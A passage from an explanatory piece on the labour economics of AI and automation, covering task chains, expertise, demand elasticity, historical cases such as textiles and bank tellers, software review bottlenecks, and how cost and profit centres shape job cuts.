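Checking data that AI has fetched takes 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 minutes, so it's quicker to fetch the data by hand, which takes 10. If the data scientist does that and AI writes the report, the whole job takes 10 + 11 = 21 minutes. If AI does both steps in a chain, the job takes 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or about 12 minutes. The data scientist should therefore let AI fetch the data, even though they are faster at that step alone. An exposure score that rates each step separately would get this wrong.

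The order of the exposed steps in a job affects how much time AI saves. Demirer and colleagues describe a job whose steps each take 5 minutes by hand and 1 minute to check, where AI always succeeds at half the steps and nearly always fails at the others. With ten steps in alternating order, the worker makes five checks and does five steps by hand, which takes 30 minutes. If the five steps AI can do come first, a single check covers them all and the job takes 26 minutes. Both versions have the same exposure score. Lecturing resembles the grouped version, because the background research and slides come together before the class, while tutoring resembles the alternating one, because the tutor keeps responding to the student.

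AI must be very reliable to complete long chains of steps. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and would take the data scientist 29 minutes on average. At 99 per cent, it would take 11 minutes. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore change how a firm organises its work.

In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a skilled worker does a short, difficult step and a lower-skilled worker does a long, easy one. They measure AI's quality by its chance of completing a step of standard difficulty. Below 0.25, the firm does everything by hand at a cost of 18 units. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, AI helps with the easy step and the cost falls gradually to 12.5, while the skilled worker's step doesn't change. Above 0.77, AI does both steps in a chain, one lower-skilled worker checks it, and the skilled worker's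 job disappears. At a quality of 0.9, the cost is only 4.2.

These results depend on the assumption that a longer chain takes no longer to check. A data scientist who hasn't seen the data may need more time to trust the report. In the two-step example, the chain loses its advantage if the check takes more than about 17 minutes. The model also assumes that the check catches every error, but at the support company a few hidden errors wiped out the saving.

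### Evidence for chains

To test their model, Demirer and colleagues studied 872 occupations in O*NET. They used data on millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify tasks people do with AI, and asked a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in a likely order. Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other. The average run was only 1.45 tasks long, but this was longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the tasks.

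They also found that people used AI for a smaller share of an occupation's tasks when the exposed ones were scattered. Supervisors of firefighters, sales engineers and history teachers all have 25 tasks, of which 32 per cent are exposed, but the occupations whose exposed tasks are more scattered use less AI. Across all occupations, the link was clear under a broad definition of exposure but disappeared under a narrow one.

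The third test compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before, and the same was true of the task just after. The difference fell to 4 or 5 points when the researchers compared only tasks involving the same kind of activity.

Demirer and colleagues don't claim that the order of tasks caused these patterns. The GPT model's orderings changed somewhat with the wording of the request, and all the conversations were with Claude. The data record where people use AI but not how long the work takes, so they can't show that chains save time or lead firms to redesign jobs.

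### Whether the machine takes the hard part or the easy part

Automation can also change a worker's pay by changing who else could do the job. Suppose a taxi driver adds $32 an hour, and anyone who knows the city's streets well could earn $24 elsewhere. Navigation software then lets people whose best alternative pays $17 do the job equally well. The driver still adds $32, but the company can now fill the job for little more than $17. The economist Neil Thompson also uses taxi drivers as an example in an MIT Sloan article, because knowledge of local streets used to set them apart.

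Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, develop this into a general model. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. If machines take the expert tasks, more people qualify, pay falls and employment rises. If machines take the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people are qualified to do it, pay rises and employment falls.

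Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required training, such as flagging prices below a government threshold, and kept counting, weighing and stocking. The two occupations then moved in opposite directions.

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018 |
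|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson looked for the same pattern in 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in a task by the words in its description, giving high scores to words that are rare in ordinary writing and belong mainly to one field. To find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, they used software that matches texts by meaning to compare official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Losing simple tasks or gaining expert ones was associated with higher pay and lower employment, relative to other occupations. Losing expert tasks or gaining simple ones was associated with lower pay and higher employment.

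The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which rose in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them. One would expect this if firms needed more or less of that work. It may explain why past studies found that automation reduced employment in routine occupations without consistently reducing their pay.

To avoid choosing an explanation after the fact, Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. The results predicted how pay and employment in each occupation changed over the next four decades. But the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which Autor and Thompson accept is plausible. If each clerk could do far more work and businesses didn't need much more accounting, firms would have employed fewer clerks however many people were qualified.

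The figures are also averages for occupations, so they don't show what happened to the people who held the jobs in 1980. A bookkeeper who could do only the simple tasks may have lost the job that a better-trained colleague now does for higher pay. The data end in 2018, before generative AI. Earlier software mostly took over tasks with fixed rules, but AI can also do work that used to need long training, so the occupations that lose their expert tasks may be different this time.

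### Jobs with few tasks

The O-ring model and the expertise model both apply to workers who still have tasks left to do. Imas argues that this makes jobs with few tasks the most vulnerable, for two reasons. If a machine takes over one task in a 20-task job, the firm still needs a person for the other 19, but a job with only one task disappears when that task is automated. Firms also have more reason to invest in automating a worker's last task, because that saves the full cost of employing the worker.

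Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. If the firm spends $50 million a year on the workers who do the task and they have no other tasks left, it recovers its money in about ten weeks. If the task takes up a twentieth of their time, automating it frees work worth at most $2.5 million a year, so the firm needs at least four years to recover its money.

Imas worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, though consultants have higher exposure scores. This is because a long-haul driver's work is mostly driving, while a consultant does research, analyses data, prepares slides and persuades clients. AI that makes the slides leaves the consultant more time to persuade clients. Warehouse workers who pick and pack are in a similar position to the drivers. A reader's comment on the essay points out that workers with many tasks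 may face a worse shock. Their value could keep rising until only one of their tasks was left, and firms would then have a strong incentive to automate it.

Firms automate more when labour becomes more expensive, which gives some support to the claim about incentives. Driverless trucks already operate on certain routes, so the technology works there. Neither fact shows whether the number of tasks in a job matters, and that number is hard to define. O*NET lists about 18,000 tasks for some 870 occupations, or around 20 each, so counting its entries would rarely identify a job with only one or two tasks. Testing Imas's argument requires measuring how much of a worker's value depends on each task, which is much harder than counting tasks.

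### When firms redraw the job

Firms can also change which tasks belong to which job. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital might combine the radiologist's remaining work, advising other doctors, with supervising the AI, or it might give these tasks to two specialists. The new job could depend mainly on a skill that hardly mattered in the old one, and the skill that justified the old salary could become useless.

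*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that when a firm redraws jobs around automation, it may keep its most expert role and eliminate the less expert one that used to do the automated task. A law firm, for example, might keep a senior lawyer to check AI's review of documents and stop employing the junior who used to review them, even though the senior lawyer's exposure score might be as high as the junior's.

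Studies that compare exposure scores with later changes in pay usually assume that jobs keep the same tasks. Gans shows that when jobs are redesigned, this assumption can make AI's estimated effect too high or too low, and that researchers can't tell which from exposure scores alone.

A job can change while pay and paid hours stay the same, so payroll records can miss the change. In *But I Like Doing This!* (2026), Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging, then spends the time saved, and perhaps some evenings, improving a tool they enjoy working on. Gans suggests that this gives firms another reason to automate, because an employer that pays by the hour can't easily stop people from spending extra time on tasks they like, but can give those tasks to a machine.

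## Whether a more productive firm cuts staff or grows

Suppose new scheduling software lets each of the repair firm's technicians complete 25 per cent more jobs. If plenty of customers are waiting to pay $200 a job, a fifth technician would now add about 11 jobs a week instead of nine. Those jobs would bring in $1,575 of margin, more than the $1,500 the technician costs, so, leaving recruitment costs aside, the firm hires one. But if customers want only the 65 jobs a week that the firm already does, three technicians can do them all, and the firm has no work for the fourth.

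Automation changes a firm's headcount in two ways. The *substitution effect* reduces headcount because the firm uses more machinery and less labour per unit of output. The *scale effect* increases it because lower costs let the firm sell more. The firm cuts staff if the substitution effect is larger and adds staff if the scale effect is larger.

### When pay is the only cost

A hypothetical translation agency employs 100 translators and has no other costs. A free tool makes them 25 per cent more productive. To translate the same number of pages, the agency now needs 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 translators, a cut of 20 per cent.

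Each page also costs 20 per cent less to translate. If competition makes the agency lower its price by as much, customers will order more pages, and the elasticity of demand, E_D, determines how many more. If E_D stays the same as the price falls, sales grow in proportion to productivity^E_D. Each translator also does more, so the agency divides by productivity to find how many it needs:

new headcount ÷ old headcount = (new productivity ÷ old productivity)^(E_D − 1).

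If E_D is 2, the agency sells 56 per cent more pages and needs 125 translators. If it is 0.5, sales rise by only 12 per cent and the agency needs 89, a cut of about 11 per cent. If it is exactly 1, the number of translators stays the same.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same condition for a whole industry, assuming competition keeps the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker. Faster progress therefore isn't necessarily worse for workers. If the tool doubled productivity instead, the agency would need 200 translators at an elasticity of 2 and 71 at an elasticity of 0.5.

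Which elasticity matters depends on who has the tool. An agency that has it alone can take customers from its rivals, so its sales may respond strongly to a price cut. Once every agency has it, nobody can win customers that way, and sales grow only if people want more translation overall. An elasticity below 1 always describes a market of this kind, because a single firm facing one would raise its price.

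### When the firm pays for AI as well as people

Most firms also pay for the technology and can choose how much of it to use. Let s be AI's share of the firm's costs. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily AI replaces labour. It is the percentage by which the firm increases its use of AI relative to labour when AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper.

When the price of AI falls by 1 per cent, three things happen:

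- The cost of each unit of output falls by s per cent.
- The firm uses σ per cent more AI relative to labour. With output unchanged, this reduces the labour in each unit by s × σ per cent.
- If the firm lowers its price in line with its costs, sales rise by s × E_D per cent.

Putting the last two together gives

percentage change in headcount = s × (σ − E_D) × percentage change in the price of AI.

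Cheaper AI therefore reduces headcount when σ is greater than E_D and increases it when σ is smaller. The rule comes from work by Alfred Marshall and John Hicks, which Daniel Hamermesh later developed into a standard account of labour demand.

Suppose AI makes up 20 per cent of a firm's costs, σ is 1.5 and the price of AI falls by 10 per cent. Each unit of output becomes 2 per cent cheaper and needs 3 per cent less labour. If E_D is 0.5, sales rise by 1 per cent and headcount falls by 2 per cent. If E_D is 2.5, sales rise by 5 per cent and headcount rises by 2 per cent. With AI at only 2 per cent of costs, the changes would be a tenth as large.

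The rule assumes that wages stay the same, that doubling output takes twice as much of every input, and that prices follow costs. It works only for small changes at a firm that already uses AI, so it can't describe a first purchase or a machine that suddenly takes over a whole task. It also treats all workers as alike. If AI became cheaper, a software company might employ fewer support agents and more engineers, but the rule would give only the total.

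### Textiles and the limits of demand

Elasticities change over time, and the history of cloth shows how much this matters. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet factory weaving jobs increased. Textile jobs quadrupled, according to Slate (2013). Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

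Bessen's explanation starts from the different uses people have for a product. Someone will pay a lot for their first set of clothes and much less for curtains. A price cut makes many new uses affordable when cloth is expensive, but few when it is cheap, because people already have cloth for nearly everything they want. In the invented example below, weavers earn $10 an hour and cloth sells for what it costs to weave. Customers have uses for 1,000 yards in total, with values spread evenly between nothing and $10 a yard, and they buy cloth for every use worth more than the price.

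| Price per yard | Yards woven per hour | Yards sold | Hours of work | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1.25 | 200 | 160 | 4 |
| $5 | 2 | 500 | 250 | 1 |
| $2 | 5 | 800 | 160 | 0.25 |
| $1 | 10 | 900 | 90 | 0.11 |

Productivity rises in every row, but the work available to weavers grows only until the price reaches $5 and then shrinks. Bessen shows that several common distributions of the values give the same pattern.

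American industry followed a similar path. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. By the formula for the translation agency, a 10 per cent rise in productivity would have increased cotton textile jobs by about 11 per cent at the 1810 elasticity and cut them by about 9 per cent at the 1995 one. US mills making broadwoven fabric employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

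Textile employment rose partly because cloth became cheaper, but the US population and incomes were also growing. Satisfied demand explains only part of the later fall, because employment dropped below the level Bessen's model predicts after 1995, when imports took a larger share of the market. Income alone is still a poor explanation for the pattern. Between 1810 and 2011, US output per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, so prices changed far more than incomes did.

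Extra demand can save jobs only if making the product still requires workers. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Most of the other occupations that disappeared did so because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or had switched to a newer technology, as with telegraph operators. Bessen expected AI to automate jobs only partially over the following ten or twenty years, and wrote that demand would no longer matter for occupations it automated completely.

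### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines changed what US bank tellers did and let each branch run with fewer of them. According to Bessen, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper, and banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

If banks had kept the same number of branches, they would have needed 35 per cent fewer tellers. With 43 per cent more branches, the fall in urban areas works out at only about 7 per cent, and Bessen reports that total teller jobs did not fall as the machines spread. Cash machines were probably not the only cause of the growth in branches, because the United States also relaxed its limits on where banks could open branches during this period.

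The expansion ended soon afterwards. The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000 (Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2025). The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and expects 13 per cent fewer by 2035.

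The Bureau attributes much of the decline to online banking, including apps that let people deposit cheques by phone. Cash machines had given banks a reason to open more branches by making each one cheaper to run, but mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit. The Bureau also expects the number of tellers in each branch to fall as banks adopt video kiosks that let one teller serve several locations and machines that issue debit cards. In the 1990s, the extra branches offset most of this kind of saving. Now that branches are closing, teller numbers fall both because there are fewer branches and because each branch has fewer tellers.

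The evidence on bank tellers shows only that a growing number of branches protected their jobs for a couple of decades, though commentators often cite it as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs. Someone who became a teller in 1990 could have spent most of a career in the job, but new tellers in 2010 were entering a shrinking occupation.

### When customers don't get the saving

The scale effect occurs only if the firm charges less or offers something better. If the translation agency keeps the whole saving as profit, its customers have no reason to order more, and it needs 20 per cent fewer translators whatever the elasticity of demand. The table shows how its headcount changes after the 25 per cent productivity gain if it passes on none, half or all of the saving.

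| Elasticity of demand | Price unchanged | Price falls 10% | Price falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20% | −16% | −11% |
| 1 | −20% | −11% | 0% |
| 2 | −20% | −1% | +25% |
| 3 | −20% | +10% | +56% |

Even where customers are very responsive, passing on half the saving may not be enough to prevent job cuts. How much a firm passes on depends on its competitors and its customers. A firm with many close rivals has to pass on nearly all of it once those rivals have the same tool. A firm with no rivals, whose customers become much more responsive as the price rises, may find it most profitable to pass on only half. It could also spend the saving on new products, which would create jobs that the table leaves out.

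A machine may also save a firm so little that it has almost nothing to pass on in lower prices. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers fare better when a machine far outperforms them than when it is only slightly better, because a slightly better machine takes their jobs without making anything much cheaper.

Suppose each translation costs $100 in labour, half for a first draft and half for revision, and E_D is 2. If a machine produces the draft for $48, the price falls by only 2 per cent, sales rise by 4 per cent and the agency needs 48 per cent fewer people. If the machine costs $5 per draft, the price falls to $55 and sales more than triple, so the agency needs 65 per cent more people, all of them revising. Staff numbers stay the same if the machine costs about $21 per draft. Between $21 and $50, the agency gains by using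 the machine and ends up with a smaller staff.

The gain at $5 depends on the price falling far enough and on demand staying elastic as it falls. The history of cloth gives reason to doubt that demand will stay elastic. The people who used to draft must also be able to revise. AI Frontiers acknowledges that displaced workers may not find equally good work and that rapid automation gives them little time to adjust.

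Some departments have no scale effect, because a budget fixes how much they produce. A payroll office that becomes 25 per cent more productive doesn't have more payslips to issue.

### Bottlenecks after the automated step

A large saving on one step of production may barely change the price of the finished product. AI Frontiers gives the example of corn, which sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. The rest pays for transport, processing, packaging and retail. If farms gave corn away, the bag would still cost about $3.90. At an elasticity of 2, that price cut would raise sales by only about 5 per cent.

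The later steps can also limit how much a firm produces, which seems to be happening in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before accepting.

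He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. The gain was about 12 per cent at first and grew to 46 per cent as people used the tools more. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once. It may have come from better AI models and AI reviewers, or from something unrelated, so the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

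The researchers could not assign AI at random, and the developers who used it most may have been the most productive anyway. The company also offered unusually good conditions, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Gains were 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, though the 12 per cent estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting them. Some of them were probably managers returning to programming, so the increase doesn't measure growth in staff. Still, the company used AI to produce more code rather than to produce the same amount with fewer people.

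The number of code reviewers rose by only half, so each had twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Reviewers left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests quality didn't drop suddenly. That measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company's monthly spending per developer on one of its AI tools, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, much faster than the number of pull requests.

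### How much of the extra code reaches customers

A firm earns nothing from a pull request until the change becomes part of something it can sell. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software from the first line of code to its release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier and compared the two for 30 weeks.

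The tools came in three generations, from software that suggests the next few lines to agents that work alone on a whole task. The table shows the combined effect of using all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
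| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. To produce the same output as before, a company would need 36 programmers for every 100 it had if output is measured in commits, but 77 if it is measured in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the people who check and release it. If θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 per cent more from the stage before, the most that unlimited code could raise output at the next stage is

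(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With their estimates of 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, this comes to 1.59, so even if code were free and unlimited, output at the next stage would rise by at most 59 per cent unless people worked more or AI helped there too. By the same calculation, this limit would fall to 32 per cent one stage later and 20 per cent the stage after that.

The estimates are based on the earliest tools, which only help write code. Agents raised the number of pull requests more than the model predicts, probably because they also do some of the later work. The limit should therefore rise as AI takes over more stages.

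Bottlenecks hold back sales, which weakens the scale effect, but they also make people harder to replace, which weakens the substitution effect. If 0.25 were the right value of σ in the rule for AI and labour, cheaper AI would reduce programming jobs only if E_D were below 0.25. This comparison is loose because the estimate describes how stages fit together, not how a firm divides its whole budget between AI and people.

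Developers often adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period, which could exaggerate its estimated effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 per cent, compared with 109 per cent for AI agents that work alongside a developer. The result for releases is less certain. Releases rose by 29 per cent among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own interactive agent. The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

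A program still needs users after its release. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions also increased sharply, but total use of each month's new apps stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

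The extra apps may be worse, or people may have trouble finding good ones among so many. The data can't show which explanation is right, but a software company would need more designers and testers in the first case and would do better to hire marketing staff in the second.

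## Cost centres and profit centres

A software company can count the tickets its support agents answer and the releases its programmers complete, and it can see what each department spends, but it can't easily measure how much margin either group adds. Many firms therefore judge whole departments by their accounts, and how they do this affects which workers lose their jobs when software makes a department more productive.

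### What a manager answers for

Accountants call a department a *responsibility centre* when one manager is responsible for its results. The types of centre differ in which results the manager is judged on. The examples below come from the OpenStax textbook chapter *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers*.

| Type | What the manager answers for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost centre | Costs | A department store's cleaners |
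| Discretionary cost centre | Costs with no clear link to output | Human resources |
| Revenue centre | Revenue | An airline's reservations group |
| Profit centre | Revenue minus costs | A coffee chain's branch |
| Investment centre | Profit, and the capital used to earn it | A retailer's northern region |

These labels describe the firm's bookkeeping. A cost centre gets no credit for revenue, but it may still help bring it in. In OpenStax's example, an imaginary department store has an unusually snowy December. The cleaners work overtime to clear the entrances and buy extra salt and mops, so they overspend their budget by $980, or 5.2 per cent. The children's clothing department, a profit centre, makes $3,891 more profit than planned. Customers say the store was easier to enter than others nearby, and its managers praise the head of cleaning. Someone who saw only the two departments' reports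 might have concluded that the store should spend less on cleaning.

### What headquarters has to know

Firms need several kinds of centre because the people at the top don't know everything. Jensen and Meckling, in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, start from the fact that some knowledge, such as a shop manager's sense of what local customers will buy, is hard to pass on. A firm gains by letting the people who have this knowledge make the decisions that depend on it. But those people have their own interests, so the firm needs a way to hold them to account.

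*Specific Knowledge and Divisional Performance Measurement* (Jensen and Meckling, 2009) uses this idea to explain when each kind of centre works. Cost centres work when headquarters knows the department's costs, the demand for its work, and the right quality and mix of output. Headquarters then sets a target for the department to meet at the lowest cost. If headquarters doesn't know what good work looks like, the department can save money by doing bad work. *Cost Centers Versus Profit Centers*, a chapter on managerial economics, warns that such a department may cut corners on quality and avoid innovations that cost more at first. A support department told to answer 100,000 tickets a year at the lowest cost has no reason to write a full reply if a curt one also counts as an answer.

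Revenue centres need a well-informed headquarters too. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and a sales team can sell 100 units at $100 or 150 units at $80. The lower price brings in $12,000 instead of $10,000, so a team judged on revenue will prefer it. But the margin falls from $4,000 to $3,000. Headquarters can prevent this by fixing the price at $100, if it knows the cost and how customers will respond.

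When local managers know much more than headquarters, firms tend to make their units profit centres. Jensen and Meckling add that this works best when the units depend little on one another. In the snowy store, cleaning and clothing depended heavily on each other. If every department had been a profit centre, each would have gained from a clear path to the door but preferred another department to pay for it.

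Investment centres, where managers also decide on major capital spending, suit capital-intensive work in which headquarters can't easily tell which investments are best. How the firm measures these managers' performance then affects which machines it buys. Suppose a division earns $2 million a year on assets of $10 million, a return of 20 per cent. A $1 million machine would raise its yearly profit by $120,000, and the capital would cost the firm 8 per cent a year, or $80,000. The firm would gain $40,000 a year, but the division's return would fall to 19.3 per cent, so a manager judged on return would refuse the machine. For managers who control investment, Jensen and Meckling recommend *Economic Value Added*, which subtracts the cost of capital from profit. The machine would raise the division's Economic Value Added from $1.2 million to $1.24 million.

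The manager of a cost centre can make the opposite mistake. If the department's budget includes wages but another budget pays for equipment, the manager will want machines even if they cost the firm more than they save.

### "Nobody ever outsources Profit Centers"

The terms also appear in career advice. In 2011 Patrick McKenzie, who ran a small software business, told young engineers on the blog Kalzumeus to get as close to a profit centre as they could. He defined profit centres as the people who bring in the money, such as partners at law firms and salespeople at software companies, and everyone else as a cost centre. He wrote that people near a profit centre get higher pay and more respect. Engineers, in his view, are usually very expensive cost centres, so managers look for ways to replace them with cheaper staff abroad, whereas "Nobody ever outsources Profit Centers".

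McKenzie uses the terms differently from accountants. The textbook chapter *Decentralisation and Transfer Pricing* (CAUL OER Collective) treats sales as the typical revenue centre, because its manager isn't responsible for costs. McKenzie credits the management writer Peter Drucker with both terms, but a passage by Drucker, reprinted as *Information for Strategy* (2017), gives the popular division little support. Inside an organisation, Drucker wrote, "there are only cost centers", and the only profit centre is a customer whose cheque hasn't bounced. In a line in the Drucker Institute's *The Drucker Quote Library*, he counted marketing and innovation as the two functions that produce results and everything else as a cost. By that definition, engineers who develop new products would produce results.

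One of McKenzie's examples shows how much a cost centre can add. An online form for travel expenses might save a company with 2,000 employees 5,000 hours of work a year. At a loaded cost of $50 an hour, the form is worth $250,000 a year, though no customer sees it. McKenzie therefore tells engineers to describe their work by the revenue it added or the costs it saved, which comes close to the hiring test. McKenzie adds, more cynically, that status generally goes to people who "successfully take credit" for such gains, whether or not they were responsible for them.

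The advice fits a bank's in-house programmers better than programmers at a software company, who make the product customers buy. It also overstates the value of working close to revenue. McKenzie mentions an engineer who wrote the billing code that handles 97 per cent of Google's revenue. Google would have collected nearly all of that money if another capable engineer had written the code, so the 97 per cent is a poor measure of what this engineer added. Designing a billing system that nobody can cheat is a rare skill, and employers pay for rare skills in cost centres and profit centres alike. An engineer can also become hard to replace by staying at one company for ten years and learning how its products and people work.

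More recent advice keeps the basic idea but loosens the definition. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Profit Centers vs Cost Centers at Tech Companies*, a 2022 newsletter issue, notes that executives may see a sales department as a profit centre even when it costs more than it brings in. It also describes an engineer at Bolt, an online payments company, whose team was building software to sign up merchants automatically. Bolt had just laid off about 30 per cent of its staff, but nobody in the engineer's part of the company lost their job. The newsletter calls the team a profit centre, though the engineer's explanation was that it reduced costs and let the company grow. If a profit centre is any team that executives consider essential, we would expect its members to keep their jobs.

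Goedecke, in *Knowing where your engineer salary comes from*, warns that people whose work has no clear connection to profit depend on a manager who likes the work, or on nobody checking. The same work may be profitable at one company and not at another. If making Google's products accessible to people with poor eyesight raised revenue by 2 per cent, it would bring in more than $5 billion a year. At a company with $5 million in revenue, 2 per cent is $100,000, which may not cover one engineer. Goedecke's calculation overstates the case for Google, since only the margin on the extra revenue can pay for the team, but the point about scale still holds.

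### Where a productivity gain goes

Suppose a company employs 20 support agents and 20 salespeople, who each cost $60,000 a year, and new software makes both groups 25 per cent more productive. Customers send in as many tickets as before, so 16 agents can now answer them all, and the support budget falls by $240,000.

The salespeople can contact 25 per cent more customers, which is equivalent to hiring five more of them. If five more salespeople would each add $80,000 of margin, the company gains $400,000 by keeping all 20 people, compared with $240,000 from dismissing four. If few customers are left to win over and each would add only $30,000, keeping everyone gains $150,000, so dismissing four is more profitable. The two choices are equally profitable at $48,000 each. A profit centre can therefore use higher productivity to increase sales, while a cost centre can only use it to save money.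 But a profit centre still loses staff when demand doesn't respond enough, as under the elasticity rule.

A support department's output is fixed partly because headquarters sets it. The four agents no longer needed for tickets could call customers who seem likely to cancel. If those calls preserved $300,000 of margin a year, the company would gain more by keeping the agents than by saving the $240,000 they cost. But the head of support would have to defend a budget $240,000 higher than the tickets require, while the sales department recorded the $300,000. Jensen and Meckling's condition fails here because headquarters has set the wrong output.

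Cost figures can also hide a fall in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba used an AI assistant. The assistant shortened response times by about 12 per cent for the weakest fifth of agents but lengthened them by about 9 per cent for the strongest fifth. The share of the strongest agents' customers who got in touch again within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points.

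Repeat contacts of this kind can make a department look more efficient. If a company cuts the cost of a ticket from $6 to $5 but a third of its customers now have to write in twice, the average cost of solving a problem rises to $6.67. A manager who watches only the cost per ticket would report a saving of 17 per cent.

### When the accounts credit the wrong department

Suppose the company dismisses 10 of its original 20 support agents. The support budget shows a saving of $600,000 a year. But customers wait longer for help, some of them don't renew their subscriptions, and the company loses $700,000 of margin, which leaves it $100,000 worse off. Because renewals appear in the sales department's accounts, the cuts seem to have saved money and the loss seems to come from a bad year in sales.

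The company might still have gained by dismissing fewer of the 20. If the first five dismissals cost $150,000 in renewals and the next five cost $550,000, stopping at five would have been best, with a gain of $150,000. To find where to stop, the company could give a randomly chosen group of customers slower support for a year and compare their renewals with everyone else's.

A sales team can get too much credit in the same way. Suppose a team costs $1.5 million a year and the accounts credit it with $5 million of margin. If $4 million of that would have come in anyway, from customers who had already decided to buy, the team adds only $1 million of margin. It therefore loses the company $500,000 a year, though the accounts show a profit of $3.5 million. A smaller team that dealt only with undecided customers might well pay for itself.

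eBay discovered an error of this kind in its advertising. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe what happened when the company stopped paying for some of its adverts on search engines. In March 2012 it switched off adverts on Yahoo and MSN that appeared when people searched for terms including the word "eBay". Almost all the lost visitors, 99.5 per cent, clicked on the free search result instead.

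eBay then switched off adverts for all other search terms on Google for 60 days, in randomly chosen areas that accounted for 30 per cent of its US traffic. Sales barely changed. A standard statistical comparison of spending and sales had suggested a return of over 4,100 per cent, or about $42 back for each dollar. The experiment put the return at −63 per cent, or 37 cents back for each dollar. The uncertainty is wide, from −124 to −3 per cent, but even the best case is a loss. Adverts did attract new users and people who bought only once or twice a year. Most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought anyway.

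Blake and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and a little-known company might gain much more from advertising. All three researchers worked for eBay's research labs at the time, which is some reason to trust a finding that reflected badly on eBay's spending.

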